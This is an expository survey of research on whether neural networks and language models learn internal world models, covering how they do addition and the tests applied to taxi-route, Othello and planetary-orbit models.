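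Suppose a linear map treats the sum g + n as one variable. The sum is −3 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman". Copying the second value into the first sentence raises the sum by 4, which the map divides equally between g and n. The new values are g = 0 and n = 1, so the model writes "are". The swap makes it look as if the model chooses the verb by the noun's gender, although gender normally has no effect on the verb. The researchers found such false features in real models performing grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that a correct account of a network's computation must pass the swap test, but that passing it is not sufficient to show the account is correct, even with linear maps.

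The Othello edits are less vulnerable to this problem because the researchers trained their probes only to read the board, and never adjusted them to produce the expected change in moves. A map trained on the outputs of swaps can create a connection that the network does not normally use, but a probe trained only on board positions seems unlikely to do so by accident for a thousand different edits. The edits still support a narrower claim than a successful swap test would. They show that the predicted moves depend on the represented board, but not which algorithm updates it.

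## How language models add numbers

Addition is better than Othello for tracing a whole computation because we know correct methods for adding and can check each intermediate value, such as the digit carried from one column to the next.

### Adding angles

In modular addition, numbers start again from zero when they reach a fixed limit, the modulus. With a modulus of 12, as on a clock face, 8 + 7 = 3. Experiments usually use a larger modulus. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) uses 113, which gives 12,769 possible sums, and trains small networks on a random 30% of them. Such networks typically memorise the training sums first and only much later get the others right, a delay that researchers call grokking.

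*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) analyses the weights of a network after this change. The network represents each number as an angle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. It stores an angle as a cosine and a sine, so it needs these identities:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

On the clock face, each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 is 240 degrees and 7 is 210 degrees. The cosine and sine are −0.50 and −0.87 for 8, and −0.87 and −0.50 for 7. The angle addition identities give a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1 for the sum, which is an angle of 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock.

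The network then scores every possible answer c by how close its angle is to the angle of the sum. A single circle with 113 numbers would make this unreliable, because the correct answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998. The network therefore uses several circles, with a different step size k on each:

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

The network in *Progress measures for grokking* used five circles, with frequencies k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and its neighbours score about −2. The weights that produce the scores contained almost only these five frequencies.

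This method is a general procedure because it works for every pair of numbers, including those left out of training. It also fits the definition of a world model, because the angle represents the number and the rotation represents how adding changes it. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that different training settings can lead to different mechanisms, and according to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024), one network can run several in parallel.

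### Many neurons, each with a simple rule

Language models learn addition as a by-product of predicting text. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They used short problems such as "226 − 68 =", in which each number is a single token. To find which parts of a model affect its answer, they replaced the activations of one part at a time with those from a different problem and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed.

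In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads, which move information between tokens, copy the numbers to the last position. Neurons in the second half of the network then produce the answer. The circuit kept 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score of the correct answer, when the researchers replaced all activations outside it with averages. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for correct answers.

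Many of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and others respond to an even first number or to a particular remainder. Each neuron slightly raises the scores of the answers that fit its pattern. For example, if one neuron responds to results from 150 to 180, another to results ending in 8, and a third to results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, only 158 gets a higher score from all three.

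Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one such pattern and called the mechanism a "bag of heuristics". Switching off all the neurons for one pattern reduced accuracy on the problems it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. The remaining patterns were often still enough to produce the right answer. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer, chosen from all the patterns that applied to a problem, reduced accuracy almost to zero.

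The researchers also compared problems the model got right with problems it got wrong. On average, more neurons applied to the problems it got wrong, but together they supported the correct answer slightly less. The errors therefore seem to come from rules that respond too weakly or fail to respond when they should, rather than from missing rules.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2%, and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0%.

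In all three, a number's activations lie roughly on a helix, a shape that goes round in circles while also moving along a line. Nine values describe a number's position: its size, plus a cosine and a sine for each of four circles. The circles complete one turn every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Adding the angles of 36 and 59 on each circle gives:

| Numbers per turn | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | What it shows |
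|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | The sum is divisible by 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | The sum ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | The sum is 95 |

The last circle alone would be enough if the network were perfectly precise. But neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, compared with 36 degrees on the circle of ten, so a small error could turn 95 into 94 or 96. The other circles can correct such errors.

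To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it one sum and replaced the activations for the first number with the helix position of another number. This raised the score of the new correct answer 86% as much as inserting the other number's real activations did. A helix fitted to numbers in scrambled order did not work. Removing the helix from a number's activations harmed performance about as much as removing all of those activations.

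In GPT-J, layers 14 to 18 compute the sum's position on the helix, and later layers turn it into an answer. When the researchers set all but 1% of the neurons to their average values, the model still solved 80% of the problems. When they also replaced the inputs to the remaining neurons with values calculated from the helix, the model kept about 75% of that performance. They could not isolate the step that combines two helix positions into one. They suspect that the model uses the same trigonometric identities as the small networks, but they have much stronger evidence for the positions before and after this step than for the step itself.

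### Two paths for 36 + 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku solves this same sum. They used a second network that approximates the model's neurons with 30 million features. Many of these features respond to something a person can recognise, which makes it easier to trace how one feature influences another. They then tested the proposed connections by changing activations in the original model.

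The model computed the sum along two main paths. One produced a rough estimate of the sum, near 92. The other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include only one that ends in 5, so the estimate and the last digit together were enough to identify 95. The model did not have to carry a 1, because the estimate was of the whole sum.

When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same and the last digit changed, as we would expect if separate paths produce them. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 made the model answer 91, which is harder to explain, because 6 + 6 would end in 2.

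The study doesn't measure how many sums the model solves this way, and Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. But they found that the feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in very different texts. One was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year of publication. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the answer was 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, which could not have happened if the feature were part of a rule that recognised only the wording of a sum.

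### Do these accounts conflict?

The differences can't come from the choice of models, because Nikankin and colleagues and Kantamneni and Tegmark both studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Much of the disagreement comes from looking at different parts of the computation. A neuron that uses the circle of ten can respond to sums with a particular last digit, while one that uses the circle of 100 can respond to a range of sums. Nikankin and colleagues would classify both kinds of neuron as heuristics. Anthropic's two paths use the same kinds of information.

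Simple patterns in single neurons are also weak evidence against a general procedure. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports that in networks trained on modular addition, each neuron settles on a single frequency. Examined one at a time, those neurons would look like a bag of heuristics too, but together they carry out a procedure that works for every sum.

There is a mathematical reason why a network needs such partial rules. Suppose a neuron adds a number f(a) for the first operand to a number g(b) for the second, and is active when the total is positive. We might want it to detect every pair that adds up to 5. It would then have to be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But:

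[f(1) + g(4)] + [f(2) + g(3)] = [f(1) + g(3)] + [f(2) + g(4)]

If both brackets on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be too, so the neuron will also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. A network built from such neurons has to combine several imperfect detectors, whatever procedure it follows.

Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. Nikankin and colleagues hold that periodic features are only part of it, and Anthropic's researchers found important features, such as one for sums beginning with 9, that do not fit a set of circles. The helix explains some other tasks less well, including multiplying by 1.5. For addition in GPT-J, it comes close to the short description of all the rules that commenters had asked for in the Othello case. However, each neuron still needs its own fitted weights, and a quarter of the performance is lost.

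A 2026 study, *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, makes it less likely that the rules depend on superficial cues. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita gave three Llama-3 models the same calculations as bare sums, word problems and Python code. They identified the important neurons separately for each format and found a core set shared by all three. In Llama-3-8B, keeping only 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer in the later layers preserved nearly all performance on addition and subtraction, while removing the shared neurons quickly destroyed it.

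Naganna and colleagues also took problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. They conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared mechanism rather than from a separate mechanism. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the activations in those layers may already contain the answer, so copying them could supply the answer without repairing the calculation.

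### What longer numbers reveal

A set of rules that covers every sum up to 1,000 gives the same answers in that range as a general procedure, so their answers can differ only on larger sums. The method taught in school also relies on memorised facts, the table of one-digit sums, but it is general because the same table and carrying rule apply to every column, however many there are. Rules for particular ranges of numbers do not apply outside those ranges.

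The two-path method Anthropic described also becomes impractical for long numbers if a model has to produce the answer all at once. The rough estimate must always be accurate to within about five, which is easy for a two-digit sum but would mean an error of less than about one part in a billion for a ten-digit sum.

Small networks can learn the general method for adding numbers. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a transformer to add and verified its whole algorithm, including how it handles rare cases. *A Group Theoretic Analysis of the Symmetries Underlying Base Addition* (2025) found that very small networks trained on three-digit numbers could add much longer ones when the rule for carrying was simple enough.

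For large models, the way accuracy falls as numbers get longer helps show whether a model applies a general procedure or rules that cover only a fixed range. If it applies a general procedure but makes a mistake with probability p at each of n difficult steps, it will be right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so accuracy falls gradually. Fixed-range rules would lead to a sudden drop.

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave several models 100 sums for each length from 1 to 100 digits. Without running code, every model became much less accurate as the numbers got longer. Two kinds of mistake accounted for 88% of the errors made by Claude Opus 4.1, 63% of GPT-5's and 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In one, the model shifted one of the numbers sideways before adding. In the other, it carried a 1 from a column that added up to 9 or failed to carry from one that added up to 10.

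The carrying errors occurred largely independently of each other, as the formula assumes. This fits a general procedure with occasional slips better than a collection of rules for short numbers. The shifting errors depend more on how a model reads its input. GPT-5, which splits long numbers into groups of three digits, did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three. These models can write out intermediate reasoning, so a gradual decline in accuracy does not show that the procedure takes place inside the network.

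### A carry that is nearly a 1

Carrying is hard for language models partly because they write numbers from left to right. They have to choose the first digit before they have written the digits that determine the carry. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) proposes that models use a heuristic that predicts the carry from only the next column to the right.

The sums 142 + 255 = 397 and 147 + 255 = 402 have the same middle column, 4 + 5 = 9, so a rule that uses only that column must give both the same first digit and get one wrong. Rules based on the walker's last few moves failed in the same way.

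Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, found evidence for a less crude method in Qwen3-4B, which they tested on sums of three ten-digit numbers. They define a "carry potential" that takes every column to the right into account but gives distant columns less weight:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ is the sum in the column after that, and so on. The correct carry is Φ rounded down. For the hundreds digit of 142 + 255, Φ is 0.9 + 0.07 = 0.97, so the carry is 0. For 147 + 255, Φ is 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02, so the carry is 1.

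If a model estimates Φ with random error, it should make most of its mistakes when Φ is close to a whole number. Qwen3-4B did, and the pattern of its mistakes fitted a random error with a standard deviation of about 0.05. With that much error, a model would choose the wrong carry 27% of the time for the first example and 34% for the second. As in the collision experiments, imprecision alone can make a correct procedure look like a heuristic.

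Wen and colleagues also used probes to read the column sum and the carry potential, then combined the two readings to correct the model's digits. Accuracy was 90.5% when they used the true column sum with the probe's carry, and 96.0% when they used the probe's column sum with the true carry. The carry therefore seems to be the weaker part of the calculation.

Moving the model's activations along a direction associated with the carry changed its output. But this intervention was in the last layer and shifted the activations from the typical position for one digit towards that for the next. Such a shift could change the answer even if the model did not calculate with a carry in that form.

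In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) used simple probes to read carries from the activations of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, but a more demanding test failed. Dalton swapped activations between pairs of problems chosen so that a different carry should change exactly one digit of the answer. One method produced the predicted answer in 12.5% of 64 cases in the fully trained model, and another in none. The model may spread the carry over many activations or not use a separate carry at all, or Dalton may have swapped the wrong activations.

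### How a model explains its answer

After Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 95, Lindsey and colleagues asked it how it got there. It said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens, as taught in school. But when the researchers traced the same one-word answer, they again found the rough-size and last-digit features, so the explanation did not match what the network did. They attribute the mismatch to training, because the model learns to write explanations by imitating those in its training text and learns to calculate by a different process.

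A correct explanation is therefore weak evidence that a model used the procedure it describes. In the early physics experiments, poor explanations may instead have hidden a better grasp of motion.

Written steps can have a different role when they come before the answer, because the model then reads them as input. Dalton compared versions of Olmo from three stages of fine-tuning and gave each version the reasoning that the others had written. All three answered more accurately with reasoning from the final version. When Dalton blocked attention to statements about carries, later predictions changed more in the second and third versions than in the first. The second version was not correspondingly more accurate than the first, however.

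## Testing whether different routes to the same state are treated alike

Probes and edits require access to a network's activations. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues devised a test that needs only the probabilities a model gives to possible next moves. It is based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about machines with a finite number of states.

Two histories are equivalent if exactly the same continuations are legal after both. By the Myhill-Nerode theorem, each group of equivalent histories corresponds to one state in the smallest machine that follows the rules. Histories that lead to the same state therefore allow the same continuations. If two histories lead to different states, at least one continuation is legal after one and illegal after the other.

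On the three-square line, RL and RLRL both end on square 1, so they allow the same continuations. RRL ends on square 2, and the continuation L distinguishes it from RL because L is legal from square 2 but not from square 1.

Telling two states apart sometimes takes more than one move. On a line of five squares, a walker can go either way from both square 2 and square 3, but LL is legal from square 3 and not from square 2. In the disk-dropping game, Vafa and colleagues show two boards that no continuation shorter than four moves can separate, and that even some continuations of 29 moves do not separate.

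### Two scores

A language model gives every token at least a tiny probability, so the test needs a rule for which continuations the model accepts. Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as accepted if the model gives each of its moves a probability above 1%.

The same-state test uses pairs of histories that lead to the same state. For each pair, it samples 30 continuations that the model accepts after the first history. The pair passes if the model also accepts all 30 after the second. The same-state score is the share of pairs that pass.

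The different-state score has two parts. Both concern continuations that separate two histories, leaving out any that merely extend a shorter separating continuation:

- recall is the share of truly separating continuations that the model accepts after the right history and rejects after the other;
- precision is the share of the continuations separated by the model that the true rules separate too.

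A rule that uses only the walker's last two moves fails both tests. It allows both moves after RL but only R after RRLL, although both histories end on square 1. It also treats RL and RRL alike, even though they end on different squares. If walkers rarely turn back in the middle, the rule's next-move accuracy can still be nearly perfect, because the histories that expose its errors are rare in ordinary data. Both test scores can be low at the same time because the tests pick states without regard to how common they are.

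Either score can be misleading by itself. The program that gives every column of the disk game the same probability treats all histories alike, so it gets a perfect same-state score but has zero recall for different states.

### Taxi rides in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied the test to transformers they trained from scratch to give directions in Manhattan. They built the training data from the start and end points of real taxi rides from 2014 and a street map with 4,580 intersections. Each training example listed a starting point, a destination and a series of compass directions, such as "N" or "SW". The state is the taxi's current intersection and its destination.

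One model learned from 2.9 million shortest routes, another from 31 million routes that were shortest under simulated traffic, and a third from 91 million random walks through the streets.

By the usual measures, all three did very well. Their top choice for the next turn was legal almost 100% of the time, and 96–99% of their complete routes were valid. Of the routes that the first model produced, 97% were the shortest possible. Linear probes also read the current intersection correctly in more than 90% of cases. The new scores were much less flattering:

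| Training routes | Same-state score | Different-state precision | Different-state recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with simulated traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The researchers also tried to draw the map that each model's routes implied. Their algorithm used the real streets wherever a route was legal. When a model made an illegal turn, the algorithm added the new street that would make the largest number of the following turns legal. The resulting maps had streets labeled "northwest" that ran east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers above others.

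To check whether random errors alone could produce such a strange map, the researchers added them to correct routes at the random-route model's error rate. The map built from these routes looked much more like Manhattan than the model's map did. The model's errors therefore had some pattern, though the comparison does not show what caused it.

### Forcing a detour

In the detour test, the researchers sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with another legal one that still left a way to reach the destination. For the model trained on shortest routes, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69% with a 1% chance of a random detour at each turn, and to 8% with a 10% chance.

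The first figure suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make the model fail. A typical shortest route has about 40 turns, so about two-thirds of routes would have had no detour, which is close to the share that were valid.

The model trained on random routes did far better. All its routes in the test were valid with a 10% chance of a detour, and 74% were valid with a 75% chance. At the 75% chance, the share of valid routes was 51% when the researchers forced the legal turn to which the model gave the lowest probability, instead of a random legal turn.

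Training on random routes probably helps because shortest routes show only the turns that lead efficiently to a destination. A model trained on shortest routes gets little evidence about the other legal turns or what to do after taking one. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, Vafa gives the same explanation for Othello, where random players make bad moves that champions would avoid. The random-route model also had about 40 times as much training text as the shortest-route model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of randomness.

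### Othello and seating puzzles

The contrast was even larger in Othello, where Vafa and colleagues tested the original Othello-GPT, trained on random games, and a counterpart trained on championship games. The random-game model had a same-state score of 0.98 and a different-state recall of 1.00, compared with 0.00 and 0.27 for the championship model. When the researchers replaced each model's moves with random legal ones 10% of the time, 97% of the random-game model's games remained valid, but only 5% of the championship model's did.

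This result is therefore consistent with the evidence from probes and edits that Othello-GPT represents the board internally. It also shows that a transformer trained only on moves can pass the test.

The researchers also tested general language models available in 2024 on puzzles about three people in three seats. The state is the set of seating arrangements that fit the clues so far. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution, but its same-state score was 0.21 and its different-state recall was 0.56. It sometimes accepted a further clue after one set of clues but rejected it after another set that left the same arrangements possible.

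These scores come from old models. *Grid-Bench* (2026) tests a related skill in newer models by asking them to report the complete state of a small artificial world after a series of events. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 95% of the time after one event and 13% after 64. The test does not compare different routes to the same state, so a low score doesn't show that a model treats those routes differently. The model could get the state wrong in the same way after each route.

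### A good map and a lost driver

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map of Manhattan in the activations of the random-route model, which changes what the taxi results mean. They could read the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections. They also trained a probe for each kind of move to predict the next intersection, and these probes were right for 89% of moves from intersections they had not seen in training. The model thus represents both the state and how moves change it.

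The model also uses the map. The researchers changed the position recorded in its activations to a different intersection next to the destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the model then chose the turn that would reach the destination from there, which it never did without the edit. A separate part of the activations makes the model favour turns towards the destination. When the researchers removed it, the model still made legal turns but could rarely reach distant destinations.

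The model's illegal turns come mostly from confusing one intersection with another. It stores more than 4,500 intersections as overlapping patterns of activation. If the signal for the current intersection becomes weak, the pattern for another can become dominant, and the model outputs a turn that is legal there. Many of these mix-ups don't produce an illegal turn, because intersections with the same legal turns have similar patterns. This helps explain why next-move accuracy stays so high.

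The signal weakens most when the taxi has made many moves and is still far from its destination. These positions made up 0.1% of those in ordinary rides but 5.4% of those in the rides used to test the map. Forced detours also produce them by repeatedly sending the taxi the wrong way.

Beckmann and colleagues looked at 146 pairs of routes from the same-state test. The model failed on 94 pairs, yet its activations showed the correct shared intersection at the end of both routes in every pair. They also kept pairs of 12-move routes fixed and changed only the destination. The same-state score fell from 0.98 for the nearest destinations to 0.17 for the farthest, although the model's activations still showed the right intersection after both routes in 419 of 420 cases. A low score therefore mostly reflected mistakes during long continuations rather than errors in tracking where the two routes ended.

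When the researchers strengthened the correct position after every move, the same-state score rose from 0.52 to 0.69, and the success rate with detours rose from 63% to 72%. This supports their explanation, but some failures remained, so either the explanation is incomplete or the correction was imperfect.

The original conclusion holds up better for the models trained on shortest routes. In one of them, Beckmann and colleagues used the same method and could reliably read the position at only 13% of intersections. That model could track direction, but it mostly lacked an accurate map.

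### Does better training help?

A transformer can look back at every earlier move, so it has little need to compress different histories that lead to the same state into one record of that state. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, tried to encourage this compression. They trained a model to predict the next move and also to predict its own next activations from its current activations and that move.

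The experiment used random routes and trained for six passes through the data instead of one. With ordinary training, the same-state score was 0.65, and 85% of routes were valid when the chance of a detour was 75%. The new method raised these figures to 0.71 and 95%. The setup differs from the 2024 one, so the improvement over the original model is only approximate.

Their results also show that performance on one test can differ from performance on the other. A model trained to predict several moves ahead also produced 95% valid routes, but its same-state score was 0.64. With another method, the score fell to 0.32, while 87% of routes were still valid.

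Better training has helped much less on shortest routes. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) raised the same-state score from 0.108 to 0.143. With a 1% chance of a detour, the share of valid routes rose from 69% to 73%. The average similarity between activations after different routes to the same state rose more, from 0.69 to 0.85, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. Similar activations were evidently not enough to make the model accept the same continuations.

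### What a low score can and cannot show

The same-state test is very strict. Suppose each move in a continuation has a 0.1% chance of falling on the wrong side of the probability threshold. Thirty continuations of 50 moves contain 1,500 moves, so a pair would pass only about 22% of the time. Many of these failures would not matter to someone following the directions, especially if a legal turn had a probability of 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after the other.

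The scores also depend on the threshold. The random-route model's same-state score was 0.16 at a threshold of 10% and 0.79 at 0.01%. At 0.01%, its different-state precision and recall were 1.00 and 0.97. Vafa and colleagues found no threshold at which any taxi model was perfect on all the scores, but the random-route model's results at 0.01% are much closer to those of a coherent model than the headline figure of 0.50 suggests.

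Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, avoid the threshold by searching for legal chess games that lead a model to choose an illegal move. Their strongest opponent plays the legal move after which the model gives the highest probability to an illegal reply. In ordinary games, the models trained on the largest datasets chose legal moves at least 99.75% of the time, but this opponent induced illegal moves from all 24 models tested in at least some games. It succeeded in 97% of games against one model trained on 10 million random games. Playing the move the model gave the lowest probability, as in the harder taxi detours, was usually no more effective than playing at random. A model that performs well on detours may therefore still have serious gaps in its world model.

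One illegal move proves that a model does not follow the rules perfectly, but it is weak evidence of how often the model will fail in use. It also does not show whether the model lacks the right state or has it and fails to use it. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (Emami, Qiang and Graf, 2026) reports that some language models trained to plan gave similar probabilities to valid and invalid actions, even though a linear probe could distinguish them. Any test based only on output probabilities would miss the information the probe found.

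Researchers can also apply the two conditions to activations. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) compares the neurons that are active after two histories:

overlap = neurons active after both / neurons active after either

The overlap in neurons should be high if the histories lead to the same state and low if they do not. But the neurons might also overlap because the histories are worded similarly, and the measure does not show whether the model uses those neurons to choose its answer.

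For either version of the test, researchers must know which histories lead to the same state. The original scores also require a finite set of states, which suits street maps and board games better than everyday physics or conversation. Researchers don't need to match histories to states for the conjunction test on people, because the error breaks the laws of probability whatever the state of the world.

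A low same-state score, like a conjunction error, may come from imperfect use of a good model. People may leave the cannonball out of a simulation, and the taxi model may lose track of its position even if its map is good. The evidence is stronger for the taxi model, because its scores rose when researchers strengthened its record of its position. In contrast, researchers had to estimate how often people ignored the cannonball from the same ratings they were trying to explain.

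## Testing what a model learns quickly: planetary orbits and gravity

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. This was enough to predict where a planet would be, but it didn't explain the ellipses or help with other kinds of motion. Isaac Newton later explained them with a force between any two masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r, where G is a constant:

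F = Gm₁m₂ / r²

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a neural network that learns to predict orbits, as Kepler did, also learns the law of gravity that Newton used to explain them. They looked at how the network learns a new task. A few examples always fit many rules, so a learner has to favour some over others. The kind of rule it tends to adopt is its inductive bias. A network that has learned the state of a domain should favour rules that depend on that state.

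The researchers call their test an inductive bias probe, although it doesn't read activations as other probes do. They make up many small tasks in which the answer depends only on the state, fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on each task, and compare the copies' answers on new inputs. The test measures which inputs the copies treat alike rather than accuracy, because several answers may be consistent with the examples.

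### Respecting and distinguishing states

In the simplest version, the researchers toss a coin for each state and give every input with that state the same label, 0 or 1. They then calculate two scores over many tasks and pairs of inputs:

R-IB = P(same answer | same state)

D-IB = 1 − P(same answer | different states)

R-IB measures a model's tendency to respect state, and D-IB measures its tendency to distinguish states. Vafa and colleagues rescale both so that a perfect model scores 1 and an uninformative model scores 0.

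Four histories of the walker on three squares show why both scores are needed. RL and RLRL end on square 1, while RLR and RRL end on square 2. The table shows the answers of three made-up learners on four tasks, with the histories in the order given here.

| Learner | Answers on four tasks | Same-state pairs that agree | Different-state pairs that agree | Respects state | Distinguishes states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
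| Uses the square | 0000, 0011, 1100, 1111 | 100% | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Gives every history the same answer | 0000, 0000, 1111, 1111 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| Uses the last two moves | 0000, 0010, 1101, 1111 | 75% | 75% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The ideal agreement between different states is 50%, because two coin flips match half the time. A learner that answers at random also reaches 50%, so it gets a perfect score for distinguishing states but 0 for respecting them.

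### From orbits to forces

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each, and recorded the planets' positions at intervals of a week or six months. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that assumes the planets don't move.

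In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. These are continuous, so the researchers replaced the coin tosses with 100 tasks in which the answer was a weighted sum of the state variables. They compared the fine-tuned copies with an "oracle", a simple learner that received the true state. The copies often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar states.

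The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict the force on a planet. They first used the orbits of our solar system and supplied the true forces at 1% of the points. The network predicted the forces at the other points poorly, while the oracle predicted them well.

In a larger experiment with 10,000 solar systems, they predicted only the size of the force and used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers. They ran it on five samples of the network's predictions:

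| Sample | Formula that best fitted the predicted force |
|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas do not even include the distance. The oracle's predictions yielded Newton's law in all five samples.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But the samples were drawn at random from one test set, and the same fine-tuned network made all the predictions. The formulas fitted to the samples probably differ because no short formula fits the predictions well. That is still evidence against the network using Newton's law, but it doesn't show that the network contains five other laws.

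The comparison with the oracle was also uneven. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the network could not infer it from the positions. To compensate, the researchers included the force at two points of each test orbit in the fine-tuning data, but the oracle received the masses directly. This disadvantage can't explain the whole failure, because in the test on our solar system the researchers scaled the forces so that the masses didn't matter. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion reveals both masses, and the fitted formula, F ∝ m₁/eʳ, was still wrong.

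### The same task for general language models

Vafa and colleagues also tried a smaller version of the force task on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three general language models from 2025. Each model saw 450 positions from each of five solar systems, with the force given at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The prompt did not identify the numbers as forces.

Most of the answers were poor. The July 2025 version of *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* reports that the best formula was F ∝ m₁ for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and F ∝ 1/(m₂ − 0.5) for Claude Sonnet 4. Masses don't change during an orbit, so these formulas amount to a constant force in each solar system. In two of the five systems, the true force varied so little that a constant was nearly right. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether the models could apply Newton's law when they recognise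 that a problem calls for it.

A newer benchmark, *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), has language models investigate simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws, so they can't just recite Newton's laws. In one world, gravity weakens in proportion to distance instead of distance squared, and a constant force pushes everything north. One model found the unusual law of gravity but missed the northward push, and its explanation scored 4 out of 10.

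### Walkers and Othello boards

Vafa and colleagues applied the coin-toss version to Othello and to walkers on lines of two to five squares. They tested transformers and four kinds of network that update an internal state after each input. After pretraining, every network's top prediction was legal 100% of the time for a line of five squares and more than 99% of the time for Othello. The inductive bias scores were much lower:

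| Network | Five squares: respects state | Five squares: distinguishes states | Othello: respects state | Othello: distinguishes states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The scores for walkers fell as the number of squares grew, and the transformer did worst. Architecture may be part of the reason. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* reports that the amount of training data needed grows much faster for transformers than for recurrent networks as sequences get longer and the number of states increases. Transformers also seem to learn a separate solution for each sequence length.

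To find out what the networks used instead of the full state, Vafa and colleagues split the pairs of different states into pairs whose states allowed the same next moves, as squares 2, 3 and 4 do on a line of five, and pairs whose legal moves differed. The Othello transformer's score for distinguishing states was 0.46 on the first group and 0.63 on the second, and every other network also scored lower on the first.

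The researchers also fine-tuned networks to predict the Othello board. Even when the predicted board was wrong, it often allowed exactly the same moves as the true one. The networks seemed to recover only enough of the board to find the legal moves.

This evidence is suggestive but confounded. Squares 2, 3 and 4 are closer together on average than pairs of squares with different legal moves, and Othello boards with the same legal moves may also have more discs in common. A network that treats similar states alike could therefore produce the same gap without grouping states by their legal moves.

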